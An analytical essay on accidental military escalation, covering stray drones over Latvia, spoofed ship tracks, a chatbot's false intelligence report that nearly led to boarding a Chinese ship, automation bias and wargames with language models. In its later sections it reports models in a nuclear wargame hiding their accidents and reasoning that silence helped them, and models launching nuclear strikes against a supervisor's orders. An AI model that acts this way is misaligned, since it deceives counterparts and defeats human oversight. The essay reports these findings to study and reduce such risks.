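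Poland had invoked Article 4 over off-course drones from the east eight months before the drone strike on a fuel depot in Rēzekne, Latvia. The Polish incursion was much larger, but much of the difference in response came from whose drones were involved, as with the Iraqi attack on the USS Stark and the American attack on Flight 655. Latvian leaders blamed Russia and also each other. The defence minister and then the prime minister lost their posts, largely because the drones had flown so far into the country without being stopped, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

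On the day of the crash, Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of attacking St Petersburg through Latvian airspace (The Moscow Times, *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace*, 2026). Twelve days later, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and spoke of "just retribution" (The Moscow Times, 2026). Latvia and Ukraine denied this claim. If Russian leaders came to believe it, they could use a navigation error as a pretext to strike Latvia and present the strike as self-defence.

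NATO has since shot down several stray drones. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 destroyed one over Estonia amid heavy spoofing and jamming. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) stresses that the target was visually identified first. Hallam's *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologised. A French Rafale shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June.

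Such interceptions sometimes fail. In November, jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, on a night when three other drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons coming from Belarus were also detected, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). On 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone against an intruder, but the interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder came from, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026). Ukrainian drones had injured nobody in the Baltic states by mid-May, which C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) attributes mostly to luck.

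### When the camera is wrong

The drones that crashed in Rēzekne may also have chosen their target autonomously. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' centre for uncrewed systems, suggested that their software searched for programmed targets and that the depot's tanks looked like those in Russia. His evidence was that two drones had hit the same point, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). Nobody has confirmed this. False signals could also have brought two drones with the same destination to the same wrong place by shifting both by the same distance. But that could have sent them into any field or wood in eastern Latvia, so the fact that they hit oil tanks gives Kairišs's explanation some support.

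If he is right, two safeguards failed together: the drones were in the wrong country, and their cameras then found something there that matched the target. Either error alone would have been less harmful.

People can also deceive image-recognition software on purpose. Such software learns statistical patterns in pixels, which may not be the features people notice. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google made tiny changes across a photograph of a panda. It still looked like a panda to people, but the software labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier misread it in about 85% of video frames taken from a moving car.

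Deceptions designed for one program may fail against another, or when the angle or light changes, and military systems can also use infrared or radar. Simple measures can still work. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Making a harmless object resemble a target is more worrying, because hiding a bomber is not very likely to start a war.

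### Two warships that never left port

False positions can also mislead observers without affecting the vessel. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in messages that include no proof of who sent them. Volunteers with receivers pass these messages to public tracking websites.

The British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen arrived in Odesa, Ukraine, on 18 June 2021. According to AIS ship-tracking data, both left shortly before midnight and sailed to within two nautical miles of the harbour at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that the tracks were false, because live webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at the quay.

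The false positions came from reports that someone had put into the tracking data, not from the ships' own navigation. It has never become clear who did it. Bjorn Bergman, a researcher who studies ship tracking, later found similar false tracks for nearly 100 warships from Europe, Russia and the United States.

The false track was unlikely to fool Russian officers at Sevastopol, whose own radar would have shown no ship there. It was more likely to persuade journalists, the public or a distant government that NATO had staged a provocation. On 23 June Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, while Britain said it knew only of a Russian gunnery exercise. Anyone who had believed the false track would have seen this as the second intrusion in a week.

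### How both sides can honestly blame each other

Suppose a third state's false signals have led the patrol boat at the reef into B's waters, where it treats B's cutter as an intruder and fires on it. A's officers see from the boat's log that it obeyed its rules, while B's officers conclude from their coastal radar that it crossed the border to attack. Both governments publish accurate records from their equipment, and each concludes that the other is lying.

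After an ordinary malfunction, A has at least some evidence of a fault in its own system. If the position signal was falsified, the boat's log would contain the false position. An officer ashore who had to approve the shot would see the same position, and a rule confining the boat to certain waters would fail because it relied on that position too. A could correct the error only with evidence from outside the satellite receiver, such as the boat's inertial record, satellite photographs, or other ships whose receivers also went wrong that night. In Odesa a webcam was enough, but at a reef in heavy rain there might be nothing comparable, and finding other evidence could take days.

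The third state may not want a clash. Ukraine jams Russian drones to protect its cities, which may have pushed some into Poland. Russia has the same reason to interfere with drones heading for its ports. UK Defence Journal's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia near Russia* describes such a side effect as more likely than a deliberate incursion. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says Russia diverted the Rēzekne drones on purpose. Russia would gain from a quarrel between Ukraine and its supporters, but Ukraine also has an interest in blaming someone else for its own drones. Steering a drone to a chosen place in Latvia would be much harder than making it lose its way, particularly if the drone checks satellite positions against its own instruments.

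Latvia could tolerate the uncertainty because it already considered Russia the aggressor and Ukraine a friend. Two hostile states at the reef would not have that reason to suspect a third party.

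## The AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation was due to start and called it off. The error arose inside the American military and American staff passed it on, whereas false signals from outside may have misdirected the drones that reached Latvia.

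The chatbot was a decision-support system that could not launch an aircraft or send anyone aboard a ship. The case therefore provides little evidence about weapons that fire by themselves, but it tests the safeguard of having a person approve each step.

### What CNN's sources said

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and then gave the wrong answer. The analyst used AI again to turn that answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Raw Story's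 *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the analyst was at Special Operations Command Pacific.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, who did not all vouch for every detail. The passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show how many sources supported each claim.

| Claim | Number of sources |
|---|---|
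| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The four sources may not be independent, since they may all have heard the same internal account. No official has confirmed the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment, according to Raw Story, while Schuler writes that they did not respond. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer AFP's questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). This silence is weak evidence that the story is true, because armed forces often stay silent about classified operations,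 even when a baseless story would be easy to deny.

The claim about a war is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the more cautious claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. That seems more accurate, unless the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying and did not report where it was going. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It is unclear whether the chatbot's answer indicated that it might be wrong.

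The most important unknown is how officials caught the error. CNN reported only that they "dug deeper" into the report just before the planned operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence, which says officials examined the analyst's report. If this was a routine check before any boarding, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if officials looked only because one of them happened to feel uneasy, the next false report may get through.

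### Where the uncertainty was lost

People stopped the error, the first step, before it led to the second, the act. But by then it had been passed on several times, and it looked more certain each time.

Manifests are often vague, and many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps, have both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst reading one without the chatbot might have written that some items could be suitable for a weapons programme. The chatbot combined sources of very different quality into a single conclusion, and anyone who read only that conclusion could not tell which source supported it. If the original data contained any doubt, most of it was probably lost at this step.

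The second use of AI did further damage because it made the report look like any other. Military readers expect a report in the standard format to come from a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. According to The Maritime Executive, commanders treated this one as accurate. The crews preparing aircraft had presumably been told that the ship was carrying nuclear components, and they had no reason to ask where that information came from.

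Under the law of the sea, a warship generally needs the flag state's consent to board a merchant ship on the high seas, with a few exceptions such as piracy. If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese officials could have quickly learned from the ship's owner what was in the hold. They would then have known that the American justification was false, and might well have taken it for a pretext.

Chinese officials would also have remembered the Yinhe. In 1993 the United States accused this Chinese container ship of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until Saudi officials, with American advisers, searched it in port and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise. The dispute stayed diplomatic, partly because China had agreed to the search. China would have found it harder to tolerate armed Americans boarding a ship without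 permission during a war. It might have responded by sending warships to escort its merchant ships through the region, and the next American attempt to stop one could then have led to shooting.

The United States would have had difficulty using the truth as an excuse, because proving that software had generated the false report of the cargo would have meant showing China the chatbot's records, which included secret intercepts.

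When the story came out, the Chinese response in Feng's article, published by the state-run Global Times, was mild. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned of the risks of putting speed ahead of verification, and the analysts called for cooperation on AI safety. But nobody had boarded the ship, months had passed, and President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, the month the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. China could have reacted very differently in the spring.

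### Why several approvals amounted to one

At least three decisions followed the chatbot's answer. The analyst accepted it, somebody circulated the report, and commanders ordered preparations. People could have stopped the process at each step, but nobody did until the last moment.

In a hypothetical example, four people must approve a report, and each has a 50% chance of spotting a false one. If they check it independently, only one false report in sixteen gets past all four. If the last three assume that the first has checked it, half of the false reports get through, and the extra approvals increase confidence in the report without catching any more errors. Two warning sensors that share a fault have the same problem.

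Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who appears to have accepted a machine's answer without testing it, better than it fits the commanders. Officials seem to have learned only during the late check that AI had produced the report's contents, so the commanders could hardly have been deferring to a machine. They were trusting a colleague, as the captain of the Sides did in 1988 when he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes knew something he didn't.

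Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell others how uncertain their data is. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. American agencies knew about this weakness. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported their view that generative AI should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend".

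### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security task, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and all could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often they did.

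People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the way the system was described also affected how much people trusted AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI models to three million personnel "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post. Many of them will know a little about AI, so if the pattern holds among soldiers, they would be the most prone to automation bias.

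In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested people in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify an unmarked one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

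These participants were uncertain to begin with, so taking advice could be reasonable. Students in an older experiment had less reason to rely on it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put them in a simulated cockpit whose instruments were always right. Some also had a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, its users noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases, although the instruments contradicted it.

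None of these experiments tested intelligence officers writing reports, who might be more careful because their careers are at stake. The participants also all knew that a machine was advising them, so the experiments help to explain the analyst's mistake but not why nobody further up the chain questioned it.

### The school in Minab

Bad information probably also led to the strike on the elementary school in Minab on the first day of the same war, in late February 2026. An estimated 120 of those killed were children. The target record had once been correct, so the information seems to have been out of date rather than invented.

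The site had been an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Central Command then produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to CNN's sources, cited by Military Times.

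AI's role in this is disputed. The Maven targeting system, which had Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. That pace left less time to review each target. But slower human reviews had missed the school for years, so it is far from certain that a slower campaign would have spared it.

Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional under American doctrine. It is still unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify.

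Verification would also have been possible. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour day, and much of the work could have been done before the war. Finding enough people may be the harder problem, since Shanahan said that he could barely fill targeting jobs as early as 2017.

### Which checks would have caught which error

The false cargo and the outdated school record both reached commanders as established facts, but the same check would not have exposed both.

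| Check | Invented cargo | Outdated school record |
|---|---|---|
| Label claims that come from AI | Would have warned commanders | Little use, because the error was in the database |
| Trace each claim to a source | Would probably have failed to find one | Would have found a source, an old one |
| Check the age of the evidence | Little use | Would have shown that the imagery was seven years old |
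| Ask a second analyst who hasn't seen the first result | Would probably have exposed it | Would have helped only with newer images or the 2019 note |

Labelling is the easiest of these measures. Commanders apparently did not know that AI had helped produce the report. A label would have made that clear, and might have prompted the closer look before any aircraft took off. But a label on a whole document soon loses its effect if staff use AI for spelling and layout in nearly everything they write, so it would have to mark the sentence about nuclear components as a chatbot's inference.

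Tracing is stronger. It would have required someone to find the line in the manifest or the intercept that showed nuclear components and check it in the original document, because chatbots can cite real documents that don't support their claims. Secrecy complicates this, since a commander may not be cleared to read the intercept. American analysts already work under a broadly similar rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires them to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. Yet according to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies, and its sources described similar earlier errors.

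The remedy for Minab is newer data and connected databases. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target data with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. According to Keating, Palantir, which makes Maven, has changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. That will help if the review checks other databases, but not if it only checks the same record, which would still list the site as a naval base.

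Review by a second analyst is the slowest check, and it is easy to do badly. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews followed a computer's wrong advice as often as people working alone, when both crew members could see the advice. A second analyst checking the report on the Chinese ship would therefore have needed to work from the raw manifest and intercepts, without seeing the first report and preferably without using the same chatbot, which might have repeated its mistake. This could have taken hours, but a cargo ship takes days to cross the Arabian Sea, so the navy could have followed it while the analyst worked.

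## What wargames and simulated crises show

American officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, so nobody knows how China would have responded. Researchers study such responses by inventing crises and recording how people, or more recently AI models, handle them. In a wargame, players act as officers or ministers and respond to a scenario in limited time. Researchers can run the game several times and change one detail, such as whether an aircraft shot down by the enemy had a crew. The obvious drawback is that the players know nobody will die.

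### Machine speed and human signals

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, drew lessons from a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to show resolve.

That kind of signal is also dangerous. If A's navy announced that its patrol boats at the reef would now fire without human approval, B might well believe that A was serious. But A would have removed the officer ashore from the decision to fire just when B's vessels were most likely to be nearby. B would also have to take A's word for the change, because nobody can see a software setting from another ship.

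RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain might recognise that a ship has stopped to show it doesn't want a fight, but a patrol boat's software may have a rule for ships that approach and none for ships that stop. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation says in an article that discusses the same wargame that deterrence used to involve only people, but machines may now have to deter people and one another.

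This was one exploratory game. Its finding about speed is less surprising than its finding about signalling, because the designers of such a game set how fast the machines act and so partly determine how little time the players get. The signalling is more informative because players chose to use the settings to signal.

Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, ran a tabletop game about collisions between uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for their drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to adopt them or broke them after agreeing. That makes sense, since a boat that behaves predictably is easier to avoid and harder to misread, whatever the other side's boats do. But this is the players' opinion, and the game could not measure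 how many accidents the protocols would prevent.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether military planners retaliate less when they lose a machine than when they lose people. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response to a missile attack. A fictional state, Katunia, had fired at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

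All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. One player joked about where to bury the survivors, and his team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of those teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. They still tried to limit their strikes, and one team settled on a single missile site after overruling a member who wanted to move forces into position first.

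Seven teams make a very small sample, but all three that had lost a crew chose strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar case, giving them five possible responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths can't be the whole explanation.

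Real events also suggest that states respond less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". But the loss of a crew does not make retaliation certain. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but never struck.

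These experiments don't test how people react to a machine's mistake, because Katunia fired on purpose and the drone was remotely piloted. Applied to the reef incident, they suggest that B's leaders would want to strike back after losing four people, and that A would find it easier to stop if B sank only the patrol boat.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his phrase for this, "new rungs on the escalation ladder". The overall effect depends on how many clashes occur and how likely each is to escalate. In a hypothetical example, if crewed aircraft clashed ten times a year and each clash had a 20% chance of escalating, two would escalate on average. If drones raised the number of clashes to 60 and cut the chance to 5%,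 the average would rise to three. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found some support for the idea that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation. That expectation may also explain why RAND found that crewed systems could be better for deterrence.

### Whether people forgive a machine's mistake

Much of the experimental work on blame concerns cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers, one of which could be a machine, killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But if a human and a machine had both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human.

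This suggests that people would not excuse the patrol boat in the reef example just because it was a machine. If an officer had approved the shot after the software misidentified the cutter, people would probably blame the officer more.

Surveys about weapons mostly measure public support. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a large survey of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how error-prone people think these weapons are compared with human-operated ones. One well-publicised accident could therefore turn many people against them. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked the American public how much to blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that existing experiments rely almost entirely on Americans and often describe the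 targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval.

None of this research measures retaliation. In a better experiment, researchers would tell officials that another state's vessel had killed four of their sailors, then randomly vary the explanation. Some officials would hear that a gunner had made a mistake, others that software had, and the rest that nobody yet knew the cause. Researchers could compare how many in each group wanted to strike back. Studies of blame for car crashes are a poor substitute because they leave out the suspicion that the owner staged the crash to test a rival.

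### Experts and language models after a misfire

In the wargame most similar to the accident at the reef, the players were on the side at fault. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president as an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. In the second move, the teams planned what to do next.

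The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither detail detectably affected the experts' recommendations, but China's attitude after the misfire did. Teams that had acted aggressively in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so again after the accident. For teams that had started with de-escalation, the chance was 65%, with a margin of error from 50% to 78%. Many experts evidently did not think that causing an accident obliged them to back down, although their orders were to protect American lives first and to avoid escalation third.

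Lamparth and colleagues then had three language models simulate teams of players in the same game, running 80 games for each set-up. The later models matched the experts less closely. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

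That is a serious weakness in using models to rehearse a crisis, because a government usually wants to know how a particular rival would react. Other changes also affected the models' responses, and not always in ways that made sense. Adding the president's three priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

### How much the instructions matter

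In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

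Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare in most of the models. Those five models are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

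Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that calls to restrict such models are premature because simple changes to the set-up greatly reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Separately, they added short instructions to the prompt.

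| Set-up | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear attacks were already rare in the original version, with roughly six across all ten runs, and the de-escalation instruction eliminated them. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version, though it ended about 40% lower in the best ones.

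These effects are large for so little work, but less reassuring than Elbaum and Panter suggest. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve a model's escalation score, a different 50 words could probably raise it, and a staff officer in a hurry might write them without noticing their effect. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps only if its most likely answer is good. The score also does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

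### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a wargame designed to include accidents. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of alliances to the fear of an imminent first strike.

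On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers Payne used for scoring.

Accidents could happen once a model chose any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that it was considering nuclear weapons. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. The model responsible received notice that this was unintended, but its opponent received only the resulting action.

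How much harm an accident could do depended on how high the model had already climbed.

| What the model chose | What an accident could turn it into |
|---|---|
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | A nuclear threat against the opponent's forces |
| Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| Test a nuclear weapon as a demonstration | A nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland |
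| Launch several tactical nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in total. The model responsible was prompted to consider telling its opponent, but none of the models disclosed an accident. Some reasoned that staying quiet could help them. Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent would see both as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its own accident had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

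The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini noted that Claude had gone further than it had announced in four of the last five turns. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

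The opponents had some reason to read Claude's accidents as deliberate. When Claude acted at the middle levels of the escalation ladder, it did more than it had announced 70% of the time, and at the highest levels 60% of the time. The chance of an accident was never more than 15%, so most of these surprises must have been deliberate. An opponent that always assumed intent would usually have been right, and it had no other evidence. The opponents' mistakes may therefore have had more to do with Claude's reputation than with their own bias. A state that regularly does more than it announces will struggle to persuade others that a particular act was an accident.

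Across the 21 games, three actions amounted to all-out nuclear war, and two of them resulted from accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and, in the other, a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini chose the third action deliberately. Several footnotes in Payne's paper list GPT-5.2's two accidents as choices, which shows how easily an accident can be recorded as a deliberate act.

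At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder. After a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne's rules probably explain part of this. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. In the first-strike scenario, both players were told that hesitation meant annihilation. Deadlines mattered as well. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that a model that looks restrained in one setting may therefore be dangerous in another. He concedes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

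### What carries over to a real crisis

The differences between groups in these studies are more reliable than the overall rates. Every team in Lin-Greenberg's wargame faced the same invented country and no real consequences, which would have influenced the drone teams and the others alike. The contrast between them may therefore hold in real crises, and Russia's two replies to Turkey suggest that it does. But Payne's games do not show that a real nuclear crisis has a 95% chance of ending in a nuclear strike, and no crisis since 1945 has ended in one. Payne suggests that the models may lack human fear, or that the world may have been lucky.

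Knowing that a wargame isn't real could make players either more or less aggressive than real leaders. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and short timelines may make players bolder than they would be in reality. But players also don't face a grieving public or an election, which might make real leaders more aggressive. The strategist Thomas Schelling, who planned many wargames for the US government, thought that a scenario would almost always start to seem real to players who became immersed in it. Even so, most of Lin-Greenberg's evidence comes from officers who recommend responses, and a president can reject their advice.

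Results from language models are harder to generalize, because each applies to one model with one set of instructions. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne used. He doesn't suggest that anyone would let a model decide on nuclear war, but armed forces already use language models for analysis and advice. An officer who asks one for options after an accident should at least ask again without the deadline, to see whether the advice changes.

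Payne's accidents, unlike the one at the reef, could happen only after a model had made a nuclear move, so none of them started a crisis. The side at fault also had no way to offer proof, such as letting its opponent watch its boats return to port. Because no model admitted an accident, the games can't show whether an admission would have worked. Real governments have admitted accidents, as the United States did over Flight 655 and India did, belatedly, over its stray missile.

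## Automatic halts, from the 2010 stock market crash to weapons

In RAND's wargame, the speed of the players' machines led to escalation the players had not intended. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with trading programs, and they control it with circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too far. The best-known example of the problem is the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and mostly recovered within half an hour. Regulators could reconstruct almost second by second how the programs reacted to one another, but nobody has published a comparable record for two rival weapon systems.

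### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling that day because investors were worried about European debt, especially Greece's. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling it protects a shareholder against a further fall. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of the official report by staff of the two American market regulators.

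The last time the company made a sale this large, it entered some of the orders by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, at 2:41, began selling aggressively. In the next few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few of the extra trades came from investors who wanted to keep what they bought.

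By 2:45 the high-frequency programs were largely trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

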